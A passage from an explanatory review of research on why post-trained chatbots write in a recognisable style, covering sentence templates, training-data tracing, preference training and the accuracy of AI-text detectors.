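| News | 36.0% | 89.6% | 1.3 | 2.4 to 4.2 |
| Medical evidence | 83.3% | 88.3% | 4.9 | 1.1 to 5.2 |

For film reviews, OLMo and GPT-4o both had 4.1 templates per 100 words, almost the same as the human rate, so their large gap in the first columns comes mostly from longer summaries. The largest Llama models did use templates more often, at 12.3 and 15.1 per 100 words. The news results are stronger, because every model used templates at nearly twice the human rate or more. In medical reviews, which follow a set format, seven of the nine models used fewer templates per word than people did. Counting templates would therefore do little to help detect AI text where human writing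 is already formulaic.

Changing the randomness settings barely affected how often OLMo's film summaries contained a template. The share stayed between 95.8% and 97.8% under every setting tested, so settings meant to vary the words evidently left the sentence patterns in place.

### What a search of the training data can show

OLMo's training data is public, so the team could look for the source of the patterns. It labelled the parts of speech in a random 10 billion tokens of the pretraining corpus and listed the 50,000 most common six-word part-of-speech patterns. In this search, 76% of the model's templates appeared in the pretraining data, compared with 35% for human-written text. The paper's abstract describes the comparison sequences as human-written, but the body describes them as randomly chosen sequences that are not templates, and gives the figures as 75% and 34%.

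The body of the paper is probably right, because it describes the procedure in detail. If so, the result compares frequent patterns with arbitrary ones, not machines with people. Templates from human film reviews might be on the list just as often. The result does show that most of the constructions the model used most were already very common in its training text, where their median rank was about 338, against 9,651 for the comparison sequences.

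The timing also suggests that the templates come from pretraining. At OLMo's first saved checkpoint, Shaib and colleagues measured an average perplexity of about 200 for text that matched a template, compared with about 500 for other sequences. But models learn constructions early when they are common, so the lower perplexity does not mean that OLMo already overused them.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compared the rates of 24 features in model output with their rates in samples of training corpora. On average, headings appeared at about 169 times the corpus rate, bullet points at 31 times and numbered lists at 19 times, while semicolons appeared at 3% of the corpus rate. Part of the overuse may come from what Mahapatra calls "context shift": the corpus contains every kind of document, but users mostly ask chatbots for explanations.

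Suppose that how-to guides make up 2% of a corpus and have ten headings per 1,000 words, and that nothing else in the corpus has any. The corpus average is then 0.2 per 1,000 words. A model that writes only guides, and imitates them perfectly, will use headings at 50 times the corpus rate, even though training has not distorted its style. Headings are especially hard to compare because developers often strip the markup from web pages before training, so a search for heading marks misses many headings that people wrote.

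Context shift cannot be the whole explanation. Reinhart and colleagues compared each continuation with human text from the same document, and GPT-4o still used participial clauses at more than five times the human rate. A search of the corpus can show that a form was common, but not why the model uses it more often than people do in the same situation.

Newer tools can search much more text, though they look for exact words. Infini-gram, a search engine for training corpora, sorts every position in a corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so the program can count them in about thirty milliseconds. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used Infini-gram to search an OLMo model's full training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens from pretraining, mid-training and post-training. For each of the model's answers, the software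 finds the longest passages that appear word for word in the data and shows documents that contain them. When a model wrote a Tolkien-style story, one match was "I'm going on an adventure", from fan fiction about hobbits.

OLMoTrace is better for tracing distinctive phrases than for studying style. To avoid cluttering the screen, it keeps only the passages with the lowest joint token probability, about 23 for an answer of average length. This favours long passages with unusual words, so the tool would almost always drop a phrase like "one of the most", however often the model used it. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer. The model might have written the same words without that document, because it had seen thousands of similar sentences.

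*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains that an exact count is a minimum, since the search misses a copy if a quotation mark is curly or a line break has moved. The public index that it uses for OLMo 2 also leaves out the final, more selective stage of pretraining. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) loosens the exact matching by having a language model suggest synonyms and related terms, then searching for combinations of them. This helps to find documents on a topic, but not grammatical patterns such as participial clauses, which have no synonyms. Finding those still requires someone to label the corpus first, as Shaib and colleagues did for a small part of it.

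Estimating how much a training passage influenced a generated text is harder than finding passages that match it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model slightly towards and away from a generated text to find the training passages that contributed to it. Its test of style used a small GPT-2-type model and two million tokens of literature from Project Gutenberg, less than a millionth of what OLMoTrace searches. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes researchers who estimated how much individual documents shaped the open Olmo models' answers to benchmark questions, in a study of social reasoning. Nobody appears to have traced the overuse of a grammatical form in this way at full scale.

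A more direct test is to change the training text and see whether the style changes. Sun and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling their outputs apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They then trained two copies of one Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies' outputs apart 98.9% of the time. Example answers therefore seem able to give a model another model's style, whatever it learned in pretraining.

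Outsiders can do neither the search nor the experiment for the best-known chatbots, because the companies do not release the training data. Ruckdeschel and colleagues know of only one public service, infini-gram's, that can search a pretraining corpus of this size. Researchers otherwise use substitute corpora. Mahapatra compared Claude, GPT and Gemini models with the Pile, an older public collection. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* uses an index of about 600 billion tokens, mostly from before 2023, to compare training stages. A high ratio of a phrase's frequency in model text to its frequency in a substitute corpus may reflect a difference between the substitute and the actual training data, rather than a habit the model acquired in training.

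Similarities between closed models are just as hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which model wrote an answer, leaving Grok out of the training data. When they then tested it on Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. Grok's developers may have trained it on ChatGPT's text, either directly or through web pages that contained it. They may also have independently rewarded the same kind of answer that ChatGPT's developers did. In addition, the classifier could only choose among the models it was trained on. We cannot distinguish between these explanations from the outputs alone.

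## Comparing models before and after post-training

The companies behind the best-known chatbots do not release their base models, but several developers of open models release both a base model and its post-trained version. The two share an architecture and pretraining, so if they write differently on the same task, post-training is the most likely reason.

### The same openings, continued by both versions

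Anand, Singh and colleagues compared models before and after post-training in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They had both versions of each model continue the openings of human-written scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human author's own, so that detectors had similar amounts of text to work with.

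Their first test measured how much of each continuation appeared in a large index of public text from before 2023. For every word, software found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in the index. The overlap score is the average length of those runs, so a text full of ordinary phrasing scores high. In all five domains, the human continuations had the highest overlap, followed by the base models' and then the post-trained models', though the differences were smaller for opinion pieces. The human score may be inflated because the index may contain some of the original articles. The gap between the base and post-trained models is better evidence, although a base model could also reproduce an article it had memorised.

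Detectors separated the two versions far more sharply. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained text as AI-written but only 9.2% of the base text. GPTZero, also commercial, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. All the detectors showed this pattern except Fast-DetectGPT, which also flagged a lot of human text. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) likewise found that commercial detectors mostly classify base models' text as human, but not post-trained models' text. Since machines wrote both kinds of text, these detectors must largely be responding to something that post-training adds.

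Part of the gap comes from how the researchers prompted the models. The base models received plain text to continue, while the post-trained models received it in their usual chat format. When Anand and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same plain text as their base versions, the post-trained models' detection rates were still higher, by 89.9 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, 50.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and 30.8 for Qwen2.5 7B. The format evidently matters more for some models than for others.

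The versions also differ in quality. Base models often ramble or repeat themselves, so the team filtered out broken continuations and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to help pick sound ones. Even so, when Claude compared continuations of 50 openings, it judged the post-trained text more fluent about 94% of the time and more relevant 97% of the time. Some of the features a detector treats as signs of human writing may therefore be signs of clumsy writing.

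An intervention on the models' internal activity also supported the idea that post-training causes the style that detectors recognise, though the effect was weak in a few models. None of this evidence shows which part of post-training is responsible. Post-training includes example answers, preference training, safety training and the chat format.

### Which stage changes the style

Some developers also release the versions in between. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used four successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model to continue 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*. They measured how far each version's style was from that of the human continuations, using squared maximum mean discrepancy, the same measure as in Nieth and colleagues' study of registers. They also measured how much the style varied from story to story.

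| Version of OLMo | Distance from human style | Variation across stories (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| After training on example answers | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| After preference training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The first step, from 0.25 to 0.41, also includes the change from plain text to the chat format. The format stayed the same in the second step, so the rise from 0.41 to 0.53 is better evidence that preference training moved the style further from human fiction. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers barely changed the style.

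The base model didn't imitate human writing faithfully either. Its style varied six times as much as the human authors' did, which is part of why it overlapped with human writing. It was also melodramatic. A classifier labelled about 47% of its sentences as expressing conflict, compared with about 20% for the human authors. In the final model, the share fell below the human level, to 7.5%.

The final model also wrote in nearly the same style whatever text it was continuing. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with stories from writing workshops and from a self-publishing website. The human-written collections differed in style by up to 0.61 on the same scale, but the final model's continuations of them differed by at most 0.01.

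Training on example answers sometimes has a larger effect than preference training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible continuations at each step. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, training on example answers reduced it by 42.3% and preference training by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which training on example answers preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers can make a model's output either more or less diverse, depending on the model and the data.

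These measures show how much a model's range narrows, but a model could narrow towards almost any style. To explain why chatbots ended up with this one, researchers need to look at particular words and at the people or models that chose the preferred answers.

### The words that post-training favours

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B on scientific English. They sampled abstracts published in 2020 from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and dropped the shortest, which left 9,853. They gave both versions the first half of each abstract to continue, then used GPT-4o to remove repeated sentences and chatty comments, leaving a little over two million words from each version.

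| Word | Base model, uses per million words | Post-trained model, uses per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The 80-fold rise for "nuanced" is a rough figure, because a rate of 0.6 per million in a collection of this size means only one or two uses. The result for "radar" is probably an accident, since several sampled abstracts were about radar and the post-trained model picked up the word while the base model did not.

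The overall pattern is more reliable than any single ratio. Juzek and Ward found 814 words that the post-trained model used significantly more often than the base model did. The post-trained model also used 813 of them significantly more often than the scientists had in the real second halves. On these words, at least, post-training moved the model away from human usage. The 814 words included most of those other researchers had already listed as typical of chatbots.

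Juzek and Ward think preference training is the most plausible cause of word overuse, partly because they know of no evidence that training on example answers leads to it. That reasoning is weak, since Sun and colleagues showed that training a base model on another chatbot's answers can transfer the chatbot's style. The Llama comparison can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training, because Meta released only the models from before and after the whole post-training process.

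*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) had earlier compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on existing text, using per-word entropy, which is lower when the text is more predictable to the model. The base version scored almost the same on human abstracts (1.62) as on versions that ChatGPT-3.5 had rewritten (1.63). The chat version scored 1.05 on the human abstracts and 0.89 on ChatGPT's. Meta's post-training had made the prose of OpenAI's chatbot more predictable to the model than that of scientists. The measure covers whole abstracts, so the difference could come from sentence structure as much as from words like "delve".

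### Whether raters prefer those words

If preference training is responsible, raters should prefer texts that contain the overused words. For their 2025 paper, Juzek and Ward had the post-trained Llama write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. They discarded any that contained notorious words such as "delve" and "realm", because raters might recognise them. They then scored each remaining abstract by how many post-training words it contained, giving more weight to words whose frequency had risen more. The final test used 30 pairs of abstracts. Both abstracts in a pair covered the same study at about the same length, but one scored much higher.

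The researchers recruited 400 raters through the website Prolific, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. The raters preferred the word-heavy abstract to the other one 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward excluded 46.8% of the raters, mostly for missing a hidden instruction in the text to click a particular button, and kept 4,039 ratings. They argue that this exclusion rate is normal for such studies. But companies' own raters may also skim, so the careful raters who remained could be less representative of company raters than the full group was.

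The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. The main test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each rater judged up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. A second analysis allows for differences between raters and between pairs, but its very large test statistic compares the preference with 0% instead of 50%. The standard error it implies is about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split and could easily be due to chance.

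"Nuanced", the word that rose most, also does not fit the hypothesis. Raters chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after the fact and suggest that the word may have stood out as a sign of AI writing. If so, the original cause would be hard to study, because raters who have learned to distrust chatbot prose cannot represent those who worked before ChatGPT was famous.

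Juzek and Ward ran into the same problem in their 2024 paper. They asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without typical ChatGPT words. The 607 relevant ratings showed no significant preference overall, but when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, raters significantly preferred the version without such words. ChatGPT had written the word-heavy versions with instructions to include certain words, which may have made them clumsy.

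The two experiments only tentatively support the idea that raters like these words. They suggest that any such preference is small, which leaves open how it could cause a large overuse.

### How a slight preference can grow

Preference training can amplify a small bias. Developers usually assume that each answer has a reward, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

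P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Under this formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. Training then seeks the highest average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant, β, times the KL divergence from the model as it was before preference training. A small β lets the model move further. The best possible solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For any two answers, this gives:

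new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference / β)

*Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) describes 0.1 as the standard default for β in a widely used method. At that value, a reward difference of 0.096 multiplies the odds by exp(0.96), or about 2.6. At β = 0.03, it multiplies them by about 25. The raters' odds were only 1.10 to 1, but dividing the reward difference by 0.1 is equivalent to raising those odds to the tenth power.

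In the invented corpus, "underscore" follows "The results" 10% of the time, or odds of 1 to 9. If it had the same slight advantage, its share would rise to about 22% at β = 0.1 and about 73% at β = 0.03.

This calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate what happened to Llama. The 52.4% came from whole abstracts that differed in many words, so nobody knows the reward for a single word. Real training also usually stops before it reaches the best possible solution. The result is very sensitive to the measured preference. With a standard error of 1.6 points, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49.3% to 55.5%, so at β = 0.1 the odds could fall by about a quarter or rise ninefold. The 46.6% preference for abstracts with "nuanced" would cut the odds to about a quarter of their original level, but Llama's use of that word rose enormously.

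Still, the formula explains how raters could produce a strong style without any of them noticing a strong preference. It also means developers can change how much style a model acquires by changing β, even with the same raters and judgements.

### Regional English

One popular explanation is that models picked up some of their vocabulary from the regional English of their raters. AI companies have hired many workers in African countries, and a 2024 article in *The Guardian* by Alex Hern suggested that words such as "delve" might be more common in the English those workers use, for example in Nigeria. If so, raters might have rewarded answers that sounded normal to them but odd to readers in Britain or America.

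Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words they were studying in the International Corpus of English, which collects comparable texts from many countries. They found no sign that the words were especially common in any one variety of English. But most of the national collections contain only about a million words. A word that people use five times per million words would appear only about five times, so the check could miss a variety that uses it twice as often. Most of the raters in the later experiment were African, but there was no comparison group from elsewhere, so it can't show whether African readers like these words more than other readers do.

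In the essay *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me*, the writer Marcus Olang (2025) says that his prose does resemble ChatGPT's. A reader had told him that a proposal he wrote himself sounded like ChatGPT. Olang traces his style to the English composition paper in Kenya's primary school leaving exam. Pupils learned to open with a proverb, use impressive synonyms from memorised lists, connect every paragraph with a linking phrase and end by returning to the opening. He links this style to the formal English of British colonial administration.

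Olang attributes the resemblance between Kenyan writing and ChatGPT's to pretraining, although people often cite his essay in support of the theory about African raters. He argues that language models learned from a large body of formal books, academic papers and legal documents, and that Kenyan schools taught from the same tradition. If he is right, the resemblance would exist even if no Kenyan had ever rated an answer. The essay is good evidence that some people write this way without AI, which matters for false accusations, but it has no measurements that could decide between the two causes. Olang also doesn't explain why base models, which learned from the same formal text, sound less like ChatGPT than post-trained models do.

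### Familiar text

Raters anywhere may prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarises 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that people tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. More data does not remove this tendency, called typicality bias, because it is part of what raters prefer.

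The tilting formula shows what such a bias would do. If the reward for an answer includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of its original probability, preference training raises that probability to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, training squares the probabilities, just as halving the temperature would. In the invented corpus, this would cut "underscore" from 10% to about 2%.

Typicality bias is therefore a good explanation for why post-trained models become more predictable and less varied. But it makes rare words rarer, and "nuanced" and "underscore" were rare in the base model's abstracts. The bias could still favour them indirectly if raters like a familiar type of document in which those words are common, such as the polished explanatory essay, but nobody seems to have tested that.

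Many developers now use AI judges in place of human raters, but AI judges can have a similar bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which models acting as judges preferred text they found easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes how much the model favours predictable writing as a judge.

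### Style copied from other models

A newer model may also inherit its style from an older one. This clearly happened to some extent with Olmo 3, whose developers used answers from several GPT models as training examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) adds that the developers trained the chat version from a version that had already learned from the answers of two other models, rather than from the base model. The preference pairs that automatically favour a large Qwen model over a very small one also reward anything the large model does more often, including its stylistic habits. The English of human raters could have influenced Olmo 3 through this data only indirectly.

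Fiction provides the clearest example of a traceable habit. Hamilton and Mimno (2026, *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*) collected 20,000 stories by sending requests such as "Write a story" to small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one word from a set of 11. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, and a character named Elias in 26.5%.

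The researchers then looked for these words in published novels and in Olmo 3's training data. The table gives the rates for two of the names.

| Source | "Elias", per million words | "Elara", per million words |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporary novels | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Fiction in the pretraining data | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Fiction in the post-training data | 52.7 | 108 |
| Stories by the four models | 2,428 | 1,221 |

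Human novelists hardly ever use the name Elara, so its frequency in the post-training data suggests that chatbots wrote many of those stories. Even in this data, the 11 words appeared in only 3,053 of 78,958 stories, or about 4%. The share was 3.0% among the example answers, 8.0% in the preference data (counting only the preferred answers) and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small amount of post-training data can have a very large influence. They speculate that training steers models away from stories with adult content or copyrighted characters, which are common in the data, leaving the lighthouse stories. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly by removing the 3,053 stories and retraining the model. They could also examine only the Allen Institute's data. The other three companies may have trained on the same public datasets or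 on each other's output.

If style depends on the particular data, some post-trained models should lack a habit that others have. *Not X, but When* (2026) reports such a case for an overused Mandarin construction similar to the English "not X but Y". Human texts contained it 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, and commercial chatbots used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times. The researchers then tested 12 open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, some base models and others at different stages of post-training. Ten of the 12 used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, below the human rate. Post-training therefore does not always produce this habit. The commercial models could have acquired it from their own training data or methods, although they also differ from the open models in size and age.

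### The claim that post-training adds nothing

Mahapatra disputes the idea that post-training causes the AI style, arguing that a chatbot's habits come from the context shift towards expository prose and that features such as headings reinforce themselves once a model has started using them. As evidence, Mahapatra compares four base models with their post-trained versions. For each model, Mahapatra divides each feature's rate by its rate in the corpus and averages the ratios over all 24 features.

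| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, post-trained | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

Mahapatra concludes from the p-values that post-training has no effect. But a p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. A high value means that the test could not rule out chance, not that the two versions are equal. OLMo's average ratio rose about thirteenfold, and the test still gave a p-value of 0.26. A test that cannot confirm a rise that large would miss almost any realistic effect. To support the claim of no effect, Mahapatra would need to show that the plausible range for the change is narrow and close to zero.

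The mean change across the four pairs, +373%, is also weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, because it depends heavily on the OLMo pair. Without that pair, the mean change is about +99%. Headings account for about 87 of the 104.6 in OLMo's post-trained average, because they appeared at about 2,100 times their rate in the corpus. The one decrease may be just as accidental, since the phrase "delve into" accounts for 7.4 of the 12.4 in the average for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Averages that include such extreme ratios reveal little about changes in overall style, in either direction.

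Context shift probably explains part of what users see. The base models in this experiment also exceeded the corpus average on the same requests, by about 3 to 12 times. All 15 requests asked for expository writing, such as an analysis of remote work, so some excess would have appeared regardless of how the developers trained the models. Mahapatra acknowledges that no experiment has yet verified the proposed causes.

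But context shift cannot easily explain the results from matched openings. Anand and colleagues gave the base and post-trained models the same half-written news stories and essays to continue. The chat format also provides context, since it signals that a user is waiting for an answer, but the detection gap remained in the three models that received plain text. Juzek and Ward's 813 words are also hard to attribute to expository requests, because every text in that comparison was a scientific abstract.

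### What pretraining still contributes

If learning a construction and overusing it are separate steps, these results are consistent with the evidence that models learn recurring sentence templates early in pretraining. Pretraining gives a model its range of constructions and an initial probability for each one, and post-training then changes those probabilities. The tilting formula describes this kind of change, since it multiplies existing odds and cannot create an answer that the starting model would never have given.

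This also fits the participial clauses that Reinhart and colleagues counted. Llama's base models already wrote them, and post-training made them far more frequent. Common constructions are easier to reinforce because they appear in many answers, so raters or an automatic judge have many chances to reward them. Rare ones may first need to become more common through training on example answers. "Elara" was barely present in the pretraining data, and the example answers and preferred stories could have made the name likely enough for later training to reinforce.

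Pretraining and post-training are becoming harder to separate as developers add synthetic text to pretraining data. A base model trained on millions of pages written by chatbots will be more likely to produce constructions that are especially common in chatbot writing, even before its own post-training. This may be why the base version of Llama 3.1 8B already used "delve into" at about 178 times the rate in Mahapatra's corpus of older text, although the expository prompts could also have contributed. Comparing such a base model with its post-trained version will underestimate how much of the style originally came from post-training, because some of it came from the post-training of earlier models.

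## How accurate detectors are on ordinary chatbot text

Commercial detectors mostly label base models' text as human, but teachers and editors mainly need to know how often detectors catch ordinary chatbot text and how often they wrongly flag human writing. Most detectors either measure how predictable a text is to a language model or learn from labelled examples to tell human text from machine text.

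### Measuring predictability

The simplest method calculates a text's perplexity from the probability that a language model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of L tokens:

log perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. In base-2 logarithms, the tokens carry 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits of surprise. The average is 1.75 bits, and the perplexity is 2 to the power 1.75, or about 3.4. If the last token were instead an odd word with a probability of 1/100, the average would be about 2.7 bits and the perplexity about 6.3. A detector with a perplexity cutoff of 5 would label the first version AI-written and the second human-written.

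Perplexity also depends on the subject. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is unsurprising given that request, but a detector is given only the answer. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely appear together, so the text has a high perplexity, which suggests a human author. Formulaic text has a low perplexity whoever wrote it, so a detector can mistake a person's writing for a model's.

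Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by dividing the surprise of the actual text by the surprise to be expected at the same positions if a language model were choosing the words:

Binoculars score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

Binoculars uses two related open models, Falcon-7B and its post-trained version, Falcon-7B-Instruct. Suppose that after "The results", Falcon-7B gives "show", "suggest" and "underscore" probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the Instruct version gives them 50%, 20% and 30%. The three words then carry 1, 2.3 and 1.7 bits of surprise for the Instruct version. Weighting these by Falcon-7B's probabilities gives an expected surprise of about 1.47 bits. The ratio of actual to expected surprise is 1/1.47, or 0.68, if the next word is "show", and 1.58 if it is "suggest". For a whole text, the software averages the actual and expected surprise separately,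 then divides the first average by the second.

Formulaic text has low actual surprise, but its expected surprise is also low, so it doesn't necessarily look machine-written. The capybara text is high on both measures. Its score of 0.73 was below the cutoff of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly labelled it AI-written.

Human text scores about 1 on average. A long text sampled from Falcon-7B at temperature 1 would also score about 1 by this formula, because its actual surprise would match the expected surprise. Binoculars therefore flags text that is more predictable than a base model's ordinary output. Post-training or a low temperature can produce such text.

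The correction works less well for text that the models have memorised. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and 3 of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried fell on the machine side of the cutoff. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 90%, that word carries only 0.15 bits of surprise. The expected surprise is higher because it includes the 10% chance of some other word. A text that uses the most likely word nearly every time therefore gets a low score, even if a person wrote it.

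Hans and colleagues reported that the detector Binoculars caught more than 90% of texts by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human-written texts. Capital One, Amazon and the funder Open Philanthropy supported the work.

### Learning from labelled examples

Pangram and GPTZero each train a neural network on texts labelled as human or AI-written. The network converts a text's tokens into numbers and combines them into a score. When the score does not match the label, an algorithm adjusts the network slightly. The network can learn features that separate the two groups, so the developers do not have to list suspicious words or count participial clauses.

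This freedom is also a risk, because a network trained on human reviews and AI essays could learn to recognise essays. The company's *Pangram Text Technical Report* (2024) describes a remedy, in which a language model writes a "mirror" of each human text. *DAMAGE* (2025) gives example prompts. For a review, the prompt asks for another review of the same business, with the same star rating and about the same length. For a student essay, a model first suggests a title for the original and then writes a new essay under that title. The network then has to rely mostly on differences other than topic and length. After the first round of training, Pangram adds increasingly difficult examples, a technique called hard negative mining.

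GPTZero's training is less public. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes it as a neural classifier trained on large collections of human text and text from several language models.

Detectors of this kind are also shaped by their training data. Their examples of AI writing come from certain models answering certain prompts, and their examples of human writing come from whichever collections the company could get. Pangram writes in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* that its detector works best on kinds of writing that are common in online training sets, and on texts longer than a couple of hundred words.

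The first detectors for ChatGPT were poor. OpenAI released one in January 2023. In the company's own test, it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. The same year, Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools, and none reached 80% accuracy. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) found that GPTZero correctly labelled 98.1% of human-written abstracts but only 24.3% of those written by ChatGPT. These tests are too old to show how well current detectors work.

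### Three commercial detectors on six kinds of text

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and an open detector that OpenAI had built from the language model RoBERTa and trained on text from GPT-2. Both researchers work at the University of Chicago, which funded the study along with a Google research programme, and they declared no conflicts of interest.

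Their human corpus had 1,992 passages: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. They chose texts from before 2020 so that no chatbot could have written them. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote 1,992 passages to match. The prompt printed in the paper gives a topic and a target length and asks the model to be "clear and human-like".

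The table shows each detector's error rates at its best cutoff for each genre. For missed AI texts, it gives the lowest and highest rates among the four models.

| Genre | Average words (human) | Human texts flagged: Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | AI texts missed: Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0–0.5% | 0.5–5.0% | 0–1.6% |
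| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0–2.0% | 2.0–7.0% | 0–4.5% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0–1.0% | 0–4.5% | 0–2.1% |
| News | 460 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0–0.3% | 0–1.7% | 0–1.0% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Novels | 967 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0% | 0–3.2% | 0–0.6% |

The GPT-2 detector flagged 31% to 78% of the human texts as AI-written, depending on the genre. Its training examples came from a model released in 2019, which suggests that a detector's design matters little if its examples are out of date.

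These rates make the detectors look too accurate, because Jabarian and Imas chose the cutoffs using the same texts on which they measured the errors. Pangram's best cutoff was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels, on a scale from 0 to 1. A teacher or an editor could not have known those values in advance. Jabarian and Imas therefore also report results for fixed cutoffs and for a method they call a policy cap. Under this cap, an institution decides what share of human texts it is willing to flag by mistake, then sets each detector's cutoff to stay within that limit on a sample of human texts. This makes detectors with different scoring scales comparable.

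| Detector | Human texts flagged, cutoff 0.5 | AI texts missed, cutoff 0.5 | AI texts missed, cap of 0.5% | AI texts missed, cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.10–0.35% | 0.05–0.30% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 0.8–23.0% | 0.4–13.7% |
| GPT-2 detector | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% | over 99% |

At a cutoff of 0.5, GPTZero missed fewer texts than Pangram for three of the four models, so Pangram's advantage at that setting was mainly its lower false positive rate. GPTZero's 100% miss rate under the stricter cap, which limits false positives to 0.5%, is an artefact of its scores. At a cutoff of 0.9, it still flagged about 14 human passages, or 0.7%. These apparently had the highest possible score, so GPTZero could get below 0.5% only by flagging nothing.

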